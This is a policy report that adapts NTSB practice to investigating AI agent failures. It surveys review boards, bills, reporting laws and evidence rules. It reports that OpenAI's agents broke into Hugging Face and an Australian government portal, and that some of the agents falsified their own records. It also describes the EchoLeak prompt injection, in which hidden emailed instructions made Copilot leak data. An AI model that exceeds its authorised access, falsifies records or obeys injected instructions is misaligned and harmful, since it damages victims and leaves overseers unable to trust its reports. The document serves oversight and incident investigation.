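On July 28, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR described what it thought a proper investigation would need. It wanted AI companies to log incidents in which agents act against their users' or developers' intentions, and to investigate the worst ones in depth. It also wanted independent researchers to lead these investigations, or at least review them closely. METR had reason to expect many cases, because a report it published in May had documented 44 incidents, based partly on access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

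The Decoder describes two parts to a full investigation. The first would establish what happened, which safeguards were active, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The second would look for the root cause. For example, investigators would ask whether particular training runs had rewarded the behavior and whether the company's planned fixes would deal with it.

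For this, METR wanted investigators to be able to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behavior
- read complete transcripts, or use the original test environments to reconstruct events
- interview staff
- search the training data for similar incidents

An even more thorough investigation would include ablation tests, which remove part of the training data to see how the model's behavior changes. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggested a narrower one could give the public the basic facts sooner.

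The August inquiry was closer to the narrower kind. The investigators got their interviews and, eventually, nearly complete transcripts, but not the main model or a chance to study its training. As a result, they could explain what the agents were trying to do much better than why the models behaved that way.

METR's list would let investigators run the system themselves, whereas the NTSB relied on the company's simulations in Tempe. But companies would have to agree. A company could allow a quick inquiry into the basic facts and then refuse the deeper one, which is more likely to find fault with its training or safeguards. Legal powers could prevent that refusal, but investigators would probably still need the company's engineers and computers for the ablation tests.

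## Review boards for cyber and AI incidents

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the US government had no body whose job was to find out why. Until January 2025 it had the Cyber Safety Review Board, which studied major cyberattacks and published what it learned. The board might have taken the case. It was modeled on the NTSB but worked very differently, and it lasted less than three years.

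### The Cyber Safety Review Board

In May 2021 President Biden signed an executive order on cybersecurity that told the Department of Homeland Security to set up the Cyber Safety Review Board. Either the president or the secretary of homeland security could convene it, so the executive branch largely chose the cases. The NTSB has less freedom, because Congress requires it to investigate certain accidents.

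The order required the board to start with the SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers hid malicious code in software updates that federal agencies installed. The board never published a review of it. Its first report, in July 2022, covered a flaw in Log4j, a free component that a huge number of programs use. The second, a year later, covered Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers that included teenagers. Both were reasonable subjects, but a SolarWinds review would have had to examine the government's defenses. An independent board with a legal duty to investigate would have found it harder to skip that review.

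Government and industry leaders were to run the board together, according to SC Media, a cybersecurity publication. The members were officials from agencies such as the FBI and executives from technology and security companies, who served part time while keeping their regular jobs. DHS gave them some staff support, but the board had no career investigators like the NTSB's and nobody on call.

The NTSB keeps companies out of its analysis, but on the Cyber Safety Review Board, people from industry did the analysis and approved the conclusions. Their participation gave the board expertise that DHS could hardly have hired, but a member whose employer competed with the company under review had a conflict of interest and would need to step aside.

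The board had no power to issue subpoenas. DHS asked Congress for that power in 2023 and did not get it.

### The Microsoft review

The board's third report shows how much it could do anyway. It examined a 2023 intrusion in which hackers linked to the Chinese government read email at 22 organizations, including the State and Commerce Departments. The hackers had obtained a digital key that Microsoft created in 2016 and used it to forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did.

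In *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (April 2024), the board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. The board also got Microsoft to correct its account of the intrusion. In September 2023, the company had published a post giving a likely explanation of how the hackers got the key. By November it had admitted to the board that the post was inaccurate, but it did not change the post until March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly.

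That is close to what the NTSB does at its best, and the board did it without legal powers. But Microsoft cooperated, and refusing would have put its large software sales to the government at risk. The review is weak evidence of how a company with less to lose would respond.

The board also could not establish how the hackers got the key, which was the central technical question. Microsoft had already said it no longer had the logs that might have shown this. Only a rule about keeping logs longer would have made a difference, since a subpoena would not have helped and even a team that arrived on the first day would probably have been too late.

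### How it ended

In January 2025 DHS dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese government-backed hacking campaign against US telecommunications companies, according to SC Media's *Cyber Safety Review Board revival sought by senators*. Four Democratic senators wrote to Kristi Noem, then the secretary of homeland security, asking her to restore the board. ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group* reported that they called it vital to national security. In November 2026 members of Congress were proposing to create a cyber review board, so the old one had evidently not been restored.

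President Trump has also removed two members of the NTSB's Board, but its investigations continued because career staff run them. The Cyber Safety Review Board's members did the investigating themselves, so dismissing them ended the work on Salt Typhoon. An executive order had created that board, so the next administration could dismiss all its members without asking Congress.

### Are cyberattacks too unlike plane crashes?

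Some of the board's difficulties had nothing to do with its design. Three months after Biden's order, Christopher Hart, a former chairman of the NTSB, discussed the plan at Black Hat, a security conference, and had doubts about how well his old agency's methods would transfer. SC Media's report of the session gives his main reasons:

- Almost all transportation accidents are inadvertent, whereas someone intends a cyberattack. Investigators therefore have to find the culprit as well as improve the defenses.
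- NTSB investigations are collaborative because nobody wants a plane to crash. "Can we say that in cyber?" he asked.
- The NTSB publishes what it finds so that the public will trust it, but criminal investigators normally need secrecy. Hart knew of no agency that did both.

Scott Shackelford, who chaired Indiana University's cybersecurity program, accepted the point about secrecy and added another problem: "It's a lot harder to hide an airline disaster than a cyberattack." Victims may prefer not to come forward. He replied that a cyber board could build on existing international standards and cooperation. He credited part of the NTSB's success to a worldwide network of similar agencies.

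R Street's *The next step in federal cybersecurity?* summarizes the conditions that the lawyer Paul Rosenzweig set out for such a board in 2018. The board should have a threshold for deciding which attacks to review, since there are far too many to review them all. It should aim to reduce risk, because no defense is perfect. It should also accept that investigators may struggle to establish who was responsible and that companies may not cooperate.

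The Microsoft review answers Hart's first point better than anything said at the conference. Without having to catch the hackers, the board explained why one stolen key gave access to so many mailboxes. Finding the culprit and finding the weakness are separate jobs that different people can do. In a suspected crime, the NTSB already gives the FBI the lead but continues its own investigation. Secrecy remains a problem, though, because a board might have to withhold details for months while agents pursue a suspect.

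Hart's objections apply less well to some AI incidents. OpenAI did not want its agents to attack Hugging Face, just as an airline does not want a crash, and there was no foreign spy who might be alerted if the facts were published. In those respects the attack was more like an accident than an ordinary hack. But some of the agents falsified their records, so investigators can't trust the evidence as they would a broken engine. When a person deliberately uses an AI system to break into a company, all of Hart's objections apply.

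Shackelford's remark about hiding applies to another breach by OpenAI's agents, of a statistics portal used by Services Australia, the country's social services agency. The breach happened in June 2026, and OpenAI learned of it in August. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the company did not tell his government until September 10, when it sent its findings to a general email inbox. Johnson (2026) reported the case in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, alongside the first of the new proposals in Congress. Because the victim was in Australia and the developer in the United States, even a US board with full powers would have needed Australian help to examine the damage, and Australia would have needed American help to examine the agents.

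### The September call and the Markey bill

On September 8, Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reported that experts were calling for a new federal agency to investigate cases where AI systems escape their developers' control. The harms had been limited so far, but the article quoted a warning that "luck is no substitute for the law". An agency with legal powers would not have needed OpenAI's consent to investigate.

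Sixteen days later Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill along those lines. It would create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations, whose design closely follows the NTSB's. The president would appoint five members for five-year terms, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than three could belong to the same party. The board could subpoena witnesses but would not assign legal fault. It would have its own engineers, malware analysts and digital forensics experts.

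A board created by statute, with its own technical staff, would have most of what the Cyber Safety Review Board lacked. The statute would protect it from being dissolved by an order, and the staff could keep working if the members changed. The members would probably have little job security, however, because the October ruling in Alvin Brown's case would likely apply to them too.

Johnson describes the board as led by its five members and mentions no equivalent of the investigator-in-charge. The members might therefore both direct investigations and approve the results, which the NTSB avoids. Congress could prevent this by adding one sentence to the bill.

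The scope may be a bigger weakness. The board would review hacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. Hugging Face is a private company, and its lawyers and OpenAI's could argue at length about whether it falls into either category. The bill might cover the attack anyway, because the board would also study weaknesses in the AI supply chain, gaps in federal oversight, and unauthorized hacks that were narrowly averted. But the bill is about hacking, so the board would apparently have no role if an AI system gave thousands of patients the wrong dosage.

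### The bipartisan bill of November

Markey's bill came from one party, but in November members of both parties proposed a cyber and AI review board amid a series of technology outages (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). Lawmakers were also proposing safeguards for AI agents that federal agencies use, and closer coordination between technology providers and CISA, the cybersecurity agency within DHS.

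Almost none of Hart's objections apply to a faulty update that takes down thousands of computers, because there is no attacker. A board that handled outages as well as attacks would have more cases suited to the NTSB's methods, and its staff would get more practice between major AI incidents.

If a government agency's AI agent causes an incident, the board has to investigate the government, so it should be independent of the agencies it may investigate. Congress took the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation for the same reason. Putting the board inside DHS, where the old one was, would be a mistake because it could end up reviewing the work of CISA, which is part of DHS.

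The November bill has a better chance than Markey's because it has sponsors from both parties, but little time remains. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 has to be reintroduced.

### Bills that would act without a board

Other lawmakers want the government to learn about AI incidents, or stop them, without creating an investigative body. Three House members released the broadest of these proposals, an outline of the SAFE AI Act, on November 19. The act would require developers of the most advanced models to have safety frameworks and report incidents, with civil penalties for violations. It would also give the government emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. The announcement from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), mentions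 outside checks on companies' work but no investigation board.

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, would have companies report certain incidents to DHS. Regulators could limit a model's capabilities, restrict access to it, suspend it or order a complete shutdown, depending on the threat. Companies would also have to preserve forensic records, including the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) and telemetry (its operating data), according to the office of Rep. Ted Lieu. A third bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would send reports of dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the secretary of commerce, according to the office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran, who introduced it.

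The duty to preserve weights is the most useful of these provisions for an investigator. It resembles the NTSB's rule against disturbing wreckage, and it would let investigators rerun the model months later. But a report sent to a department with no specialists to read it may not lead to an investigation.

Congress could also investigate on its own. Toh (2026), writing for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argued in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* that the government should examine systemic failures with regulation in mind. Senators from both parties separately questioned OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach*, 2026). Congressional committees can issue subpoenas, a power the Cyber Safety Review Board never had. But they lack a technical staff that could read a thousand agent transcripts,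 and their members have political reasons to assign blame.

### Proposals from researchers

Researchers had been working on the problem for some time before these bills. Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology started from the fact that a board can't investigate incidents it never hears about. In 2023 the two main public databases of AI incidents relied on people submitting news stories. One held 547 incidents and the other more than 1,100 entries. They classified harm so differently that researchers could not easily compare them.

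Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, proposed three channels for reporting AI incidents. Companies would have to report certain incidents, anyone could voluntarily report other incidents, and the public and journalists would have an easy way to submit what they noticed. They based this partly on healthcare, where voluntary reporting had missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare. An independent agency would investigate the root causes of significant incidents and recommend changes.

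The public channel looks more valuable after 2026 than it did when it was proposed. The victim noticed the Hugging Face attack before the developer did, so a system that relied on the developer to report it would have started late. The proposal gives much less detail about the investigation agency. It borrows the idea from transportation but leaves the details of the reporting system to later work.

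*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a cheaper plan. It would put a voluntary reporting hub inside an existing agency, probably the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards and doesn't enforce rules. The hub would be modeled on the FAA's confidential reporting system for aviation, which NASA runs as a neutral third party. Staff could follow up credible reports and share them with other departments. Companies that reported would get fuller access to what others had reported, and whistleblowers would be protected from retaliation.

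The hub would cost an estimated $10 million to $25 million a year. The low end is close to what the NTSB requested for its highway office. That seems a fair price for learning about near misses that nobody would otherwise disclose. The hub would help much less with serious failures, because a company that expects lawsuits can stay quiet. Croxton and colleagues expected companies to report in order to build trust and win favor with enforcement agencies. The slow notice to Australia suggests those incentives are weak when the news is embarrassing.

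The most detailed plan gives the government far more power. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, built it from the rules for nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous organisms. It has three phases:

1. Before releasing an advanced model, the developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose unacceptable risks.
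2. If something happens that weakens any claim in that argument, the developer must notify a government agency within 24 hours. The agency can coordinate an emergency effort to contain the harm.
3. The agency investigates the cause, with extensive access to the model, and can require all relevant developers to fix the weakness.

The definition of an incident is clever because it is based on the developer's own claims about its model. Suppose a developer has claimed that its model can't help someone without cybersecurity expertise find and exploit a flaw in realistic conditions. If a user without that expertise does so with the model's help, the developer has to report it even if no one was harmed. The definition therefore covers near misses automatically and avoids arguments about whether the damage was bad enough. A drawback is that a developer that makes few or vague claims would have fewer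 incidents to report, unless the agency rejected the document.

Ortega limits the plan to publicly available models. Nearly all the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal model, so the plan as written would have missed most of what went wrong. Ortega acknowledges that developers could in principle write such cases for internal use too, and after 2026 that looks essential.

Ortega's third phase departs from the NTSB's design by having a single agency both investigate and order changes. Fixes would come faster because nobody would have to spend months pressing a regulator to act. But the agency would be investigating itself if a fix it had ordered contributed to a later failure. Companies would also have more reason to be guarded with investigators who could impose costs on them.

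### The case against a new agency

Opponents mostly argue that the government already has the laws it needs. At a hearing on December 2, 2026, members of a House cybersecurity subcommittee indicated that current legislation might provide adequate enforcement (White, *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*). Republicans complained that federal agencies were not enforcing existing laws (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). The White House has steadily opposed regulating AI.

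The argument against creating a new agency has some merit. The government moved fast without one in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. A new agency would also take time to hire scarce specialists, whom existing agencies need too.

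But the June order is a poor substitute for an investigation. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) notes that the government pointed to a way around the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national security finding and has not published the directive. Other developers could learn little from it. Enforcing computer crime laws has a similar limit. A prosecutor must prove a defendant's guilt, and no person told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. Even a successful case would not have to explain why the agents behaved as they did.

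The argument about existing law is therefore stronger against new penalties than against a board that only investigates. It would be more persuasive if its supporters named an existing agency that could investigate. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, observed in late November that companies still decide how, when and what to report after their systems break out.

### Who would respond on the first day

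None of these bodies or plans clearly includes anything like a go-team. Most provide for a later review, and those that act quickly are designed to stop a system or brief politicians.

| Body or proposal | In the first days | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Safety Review Board | No role in the response | Part-time members reviewed the attack over several months |
| Markey's bill | No on-call team in Johnson's account | Technical staff investigate, with subpoenas |
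| Dixon and Frase | Company reports the incident | Independent agency looks for root causes |
| Croxton and colleagues | Staff can follow up a credible report | NIST analyzes reports and shares them |
| Ortega | Notice within 24 hours; agency coordinates containment | Agency investigates and orders fixes |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Regulators can restrict or shut down a model | Investigators can use preserved weights and telemetry |
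| House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus | Developers, experts and officials brief lawmakers | Members propose legislation |

The caucus in the last row started in November with 26 members, seven of them Republicans (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). Its briefings could get facts to Congress quickly, but those facts would come largely from the developer.

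Ortega's plan comes closest to a rapid response. But its 24-hour deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a similar rule would have shortened OpenAI's delay in telling Australia but not the weeks before OpenAI noticed the breach. Ortega suggests that customers and other developers might also need a way to report incidents, which would help with late discovery.

Containment and investigation can also conflict. Shutting down a running agent may stop the harm but erase the working memory that would have explained it, just as firefighters sometimes have to destroy evidence when they cut through wreckage. Perez surveyed forty laws and other governance documents on AI from several countries and found that only seven contained binding requirements about stopping a system. None fully specified what people must preserve when they stop one. An AI response team would need its own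 version of the NTSB's stakedown, in which someone has the authority to copy an agent's logs and memory before the engineers shut it down, if the delay wouldn't endanger anyone.

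## Which NTSB practices could carry over to AI failures

An airliner crash is over by the time the NTSB hears about it, and the wreckage lies in one place. An AI agent may still be doing damage when somebody notices it, and its victims may not know that an AI system was involved. Most of the evidence of an AI failure is on company computers, where routine deletion can erase it.

Investigators of AI failures also have some advantages over crash investigators. They can copy a log without altering the original, whereas taking an engine apart changes it. With the right model version and records, they can run an agent through the same task hundreds of times and change one thing at a time, which crash investigators can't do with an accident.

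Six NTSB practices look worth copying: fast notification with a launch test, the duty roster, fixed specialties, a single career leader, company participation, and legal control of evidence. Some depend much more than others on conditions that AI doesn't meet.

### Fast notification and a launch test

Notification works in aviation because the operator is usually the first to learn of an accident and can easily recognize one. AI developers are often not the first to learn of a failure. For example, Hugging Face noticed the July 2026 attack before OpenAI did. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) also points out that the company that trains a model is often not the one that runs it for customers.

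Lawmakers have started to require reports anyway. The California and New York laws cover "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Enacted in September 2025 |
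| New York's RAISE Act | Essentially the same events | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe one happened; 24 hours for an imminent risk | From January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | Probably little effect before December 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | A serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The Act requires the report; the voluntary code sets the deadlines |

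California's terms come from *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in AGORA's database of AI laws. New York's come from the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). *Article 73* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act sets the deadlines for high-risk systems, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the deadlines in the code.

Article 73's reporting duty was due to apply from August 2026. Amendments adopted that summer postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as December 2, 2027 for one large group of these systems, and others have until August 2028. The reporting duty is in a different chapter and may not have been postponed, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the amendments also postponed the rules that define them.

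In the two US laws, the definition of a critical safety incident matters more than the deadline. An event counts only if it fits one of four descriptions:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from certain kinds of conduct.
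- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

There are no reports that the attack on Hugging Face injured anyone or did damage on that scale. The deception clause might cover it, since some agents falsified their own records, but OpenAI could argue that the falsifications investigators found were small and obvious. So a developer whose agents break into another company might not have to report anything under these laws, while an airline has to report landing on the wrong runway even if nobody is hurt.

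The 24-hour notice goes to whichever authority suits the incident, such as the police, and not necessarily to the state office that collects AI incident reports, so the fastest warning might not reach the people best able to understand it. The standard report form has fields for the date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Officials deciding whether to send a team would also want to know whether the harm is continuing and when the logs expire.

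New York does at least penalize large developers that fail to report. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the penalty can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, far more than the NTSB can impose.

Any reporting duty broad enough to cover near misses will produce far more reports than a national team could investigate. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020), staff in England's National Health Service report more than 2 million safety incidents a year, about 50,000 of which cause moderate harm, severe harm or death. If AI agents contributed to one in a thousand of those 50,000, a team that went to every such case would be sent out about once a week for one country's health service alone.

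A launch test for AI could ask three questions:

1. Has the system killed or seriously injured someone, disrupted an essential service, or failed in the same way at several organizations?
2. Could the harm still be happening, or spread to other users of the same model?
3. Could important evidence disappear within days?

Answering yes to the first question and at least one of the other two would justify sending a team. The first question resembles the NTSB's power to investigate catastrophic or recurring accidents, and it also covers near misses that keep happening. The other two are about urgency, which varies much more among AI incidents than among crashes.

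The organization concerned would investigate everything else. Winfield and colleagues note that airlines and hospitals already run hundreds or thousands of their own investigations a year, most of which take days or weeks. These usually look at only one organization, so somebody has to read the reports together to notice that an agent that failed at one hospital had also failed in another city.

The main objection to fast notification is that nobody may know on the first day whether the AI system was at fault. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that harm can come from the interaction of a model, its tools and the setting it works in, with no single point of failure. A company that reports too early may alarm people needlessly and give material to its opponents in court.

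The NTSB takes calls before anyone knows whether an event counts as an accident. New York's reporting deadline runs from a "reasonable belief" that an incident occurred, and the EU accepts an incomplete first report. Both states exempt the reports from public records laws and let developers amend them. Handling a false alarm this way takes a few phone calls.

Fast notification should therefore carry over, with a 24-hour deadline for anything that might pass the launch test. California's 15-day deadline is too slow for that. Victims also need to be able to report incidents. Both states accept reports from the public, but their offices only have to review those from developers. EU signatories have to look for incidents themselves, in sources such as the news and incident databases, and give users and outsiders a way to report them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious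 Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

Congress could replace the state deadlines with a single rule, since both states can accept a federal report if the federal standard is at least as strict. The law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes the New York law as being in tension with the Trump administration's push for federal legislation instead of a patchwork of state laws.

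### The duty roster

The NTSB can afford to keep specialists on call because they analyze earlier accidents between launches. An AI team would need similar work, because few governments would pay scarce engineers just to wait. Testing new models would suit them well because it uses the same skills. The US and UK government AI institutes have already done such testing, on OpenAI's o1 model before its release.

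Suppose an AI team has eight specialties and each specialist is on call one week in four, or 13 weeks a year. Each specialty then needs four people, for a roster of 32. Covering two launches at once takes two people on call in each specialty, which doubles the roster to 64. Leaders would add four people to the smaller roster and eight to the larger one. These totals don't include extra people to cover for illness, vacations or staff still away on an earlier launch.

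The smaller roster's 32 people are slightly fewer than the NTSB's highway office has positions for, but still a lot for this field. Gardhouse and colleagues put the EU's AI Office at 125 employees in late 2025, including lawyers, economists and operations staff. The larger roster would need half that many people. METR had 30 employees, two fewer than the smaller roster.

The obvious hosts for such a team are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST, and the UK AI Security Institute. Either would need four people in each specialty, or eight to cover two launches. Total headcount doesn't show whether it has them, because a policy analyst can't take a model specialist's duty week.

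The UK institute has some advantages over the EU's office. It pays senior technical staff $126,000 to $175,000 a year, compared with $52,000 to $109,000 at the EU's office, and it has priority access to national supercomputers, which would help with rerunning a large model. Base pay for 64 specialists would cost about $8 million to $11 million a year at the UK institute's rates, or $13 million to $22 million at the $200,000 to $340,000 that METR pays for technical roles.

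Borrowing investigators would reduce the number of permanent staff needed. A permanent staff of 16 could cover the four specialties that nearly every case needs, such as reading logs and testing models, for one launch at a time. The other 16 people could come from agencies that already employ them, for example human performance investigators from the NTSB or drug safety experts from a health regulator. The US and UK institutes could also share a roster, and the time difference would help with night calls, but a British investigator would have no legal powers in California.

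Borrowed specialists may be unavailable when an investigation needs them. A cybersecurity agency will want its best people back during a major attack, which is also when the AI team would call for them. Experts from universities and consulting firms may have worked for the company under investigation. Signing release agreements and checking experts' finances in advance would reduce both problems, though an agreement won't help much if two emergencies coincide.

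Two ideas in New York's law would make a roster easier to run. The law charges large developers for the cost of the office that oversees them, and it requires each of them to name three contacts for government inquiries. It could also require that someone answer calls overnight, which it currently doesn't.

A roster is worth having, but a government should start with the one that covers a single launch, and borrow about half the people for it. It could expand the roster once it knows how often incidents pass the launch test.

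### Fixed specialties

Fixed specialties work for aircraft investigations because aircraft consist of parts that fail in recognizable ways. An engine specialist knows what a broken turbine blade looks like. A language model has no equivalent of an engine, because its behavior comes from its training as a whole.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI concluded that several changes that "had looked beneficial individually" may have caused the problem in combination. A specialist assigned to any one of those changes might have approved it.

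The system around the model divides more easily. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors come from how a company built the agent, including its training and the code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as an ambiguous request or a web page with false information. Cognitive errors are the faults that show up in the agent's behavior. It may overlook something, misunderstand it, choose badly or carry out a good plan incorrectly. (The term makes no claim that the agent thinks like a person.)

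Eight specialties would cover all three groups:

| Specialty | What the specialist would examine |
|---|---|
| Logs | The agent's inputs, outputs and written reasoning, and any gaps in them |
| Model behavior | Whether the same model version repeats the failure, and under what conditions |
| Training | Data, human feedback and learning methods, and recent changes to them |
| Agent software | The developer's standing instructions and the code around the model |
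| Tools and information | What the agent could reach, what its tools returned, and whether that was correct |
| Security | Hidden instructions, stolen passwords and other signs of an attack |
| Human performance | What users and supervisors saw, how their employer trained them, and why they missed the error |
| The affected field | How the agent's action led to harm in a hospital, bank or power company |

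The last specialty would need a different person for each industry, which makes it the best candidate for borrowing.

This level of detail matters because incidents that look alike can have different causes. Ezell and colleagues cite two accidents involving the same automated vehicle, one following unexpected braking and the other a misread stop sign. A simple database might record both as collisions with similar injuries and technical causes, even though they would need very different fixes.

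The list above should remain useful as AI changes because it assigns people to kinds of evidence, and agents will probably keep producing logs and using tools even if training methods change completely. It may still need updating, because AI changes quickly and Ezell and colleagues expect the most common system factors to change over time. For its Tempe investigation, the NTSB added a vehicle automation group while keeping its usual specialties. An AI team could also add groups as needed and review its list every year.

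The GPT-4o problem is harder to fix with a better list, because if several changes combined to cause a failure, the leader has to examine them together.

### One career leader

Putting one career investigator in charge does not depend on wreckage or a particular technology, and it is at least as necessary for AI incidents as for crashes. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a "many-hands problem" in which the developer, the company using the agent and the suppliers of its tools each know part of what happened, and none is responsible for all of it.

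Investigating an AI failure is harder if the system is still causing harm. At a crash, someone other than the NTSB runs the rescue, but under Ortega's plan one government agency would both contain an AI incident and investigate it. Different people in that agency should do the two jobs. The lead investigator should be able to ask for a copy of the system before a shutdown, but not to delay a shutdown that protects people.

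The best argument against a career leader is that the government can't keep good ones. Senior technical experts at leading AI companies earn $241,000 to $422,000 in their European offices, according to Gardhouse and colleagues, and some earn more than $724,000, not counting shares. An investigator who becomes well known for understanding AI failures will get job offers from the companies they investigate, possibly during a case.

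This is a serious problem for the technical specialties and a smaller one for the leader, who mainly has to know how to run an investigation. In Tempe, a fairly ordinary highway team with one automation specialist explained a software failure well. An experienced crash or hospital investigator with a strong model specialist as deputy would probably lead better than a brilliant engineer who has never settled a dispute between two companies. The deputy should follow the case from the first day to be ready to take over if the leader leaves.

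This practice can carry over almost unchanged, but nobody has tested it on a major AI agent failure, since the METR inquiry was too small to need a leader.

### Company participation

The party system is based on the assumptions that companies know things about their products that nobody else knows, and that their interests differ enough for each to catch the others' mistakes.

The first assumption clearly holds for AI, but the second depends on the incident. If one company's agent makes a mistake while using another company's model and a third company's software, each of the three has a reason to correct the other two. In the July attack, OpenAI had built the agents and was also running and testing them, so no other company could have contradicted it about what happened inside its own systems.

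A party system could also include companies that current rules tend to miss. Gardhouse and colleagues note that the makers of tools for AI agents often fall outside the EU Act's main categories, so the Act relies on contracts to get information from them. A toolmaker whose product was involved in a failure could qualify as a party under the NTSB's rules.

The NTSB's party system fits openly released models less well. Anyone can run such a model on their own computer, so its developer may have no record of what happened. The developer could still help as a party by explaining the model, but it would have hardly any evidence to provide.

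Excluding the company's engineers from an AI investigation would leave investigators with unfamiliar logs and nobody to explain them. Opponents of company participation can point to what went wrong with Boeing and Norfolk Southern and argue that AI is worse, because the company under investigation may be the only one able to read the evidence and can cite trade secrets to limit what outsiders see or publish. That is a good reason not to rely on participation alone, but it doesn't show that investigators would do better without the engineers.

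Company participation should therefore carry over on two conditions. First, investigators need legal powers to fall back on, like those the NTSB has. Second, when only one company is involved, a specialist with no ties to it should help design and watch every important test. A university or government laboratory is a better source for this specialist than a rival developer, whose engineers would have the skills but also an interest in the result.

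The agreement should also specify in advance what the investigators can publish. California and New York keep incident reports confidential and will release only anonymous, combined information about them, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Confidentiality may encourage companies to report incidents, but other developers can't learn much from combined information. The NTSB protects trade secrets and still publishes a full account of each major accident.

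Winfield and colleagues emphasize that safety investigators normally work separately from anyone who assigns blame, so that people will talk openly. An engineer who approved a bad update is unlikely to explain why if the interview could get them fired. An AI investigation would also need that separation, which would be hard to maintain inside an agency that also fines developers.

### Legal control of evidence

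Wreckage mostly stays where it falls, and the law forbids people to disturb it, but evidence of an AI failure lasts only as long as a company's storage settings allow. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default.

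These periods can end before an incident report is due, or only days after. Suppose an agent makes a harmful mistake and the developer discovers it 20 days later. California's reporting deadline is day 35, five days after a 30-day log expires. New York's is day 23, which leaves investigators a week before the log expires. A careful developer would save the log on day 20, but neither state's reporting section requires it to.

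Ezell and colleagues list three kinds of evidence, and for each they separate what belongs in the first report from what companies should keep for investigators:

| Evidence | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted or non-sensitive parts | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with times and anonymous user identifiers |
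| System documentation and access | The exact model and system version, some settings, and links to public documents | Training and evaluation records, a log of changes, and access to the model itself in severe cases |
| Tool information | Each tool's name, version, functions and access requirements | What the agent did with the tool, what the tool returned, how the agent got access, and the tool's state before, during and after |

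The EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an example from Ezell and colleagues, shows why complete logs matter. An attacker could email someone hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal that person's confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues could tell from public information that Copilot's filters had failed, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for a request from the user or had recognized it as malicious and followed it anyway. Those two failures would probably need different fixes.

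Records of this kind also let investigators rerun the agent. To do so, they need the same model version and surrounding software, the complete inputs, and settings such as the temperature, which controls how much the model's answers vary. If the agent fails in 60 of 100 reruns, and in none after they remove one sentence from its instructions, they have evidence that the sentence contributed to the failure. Crash investigators can rarely test a suspected cause so directly.

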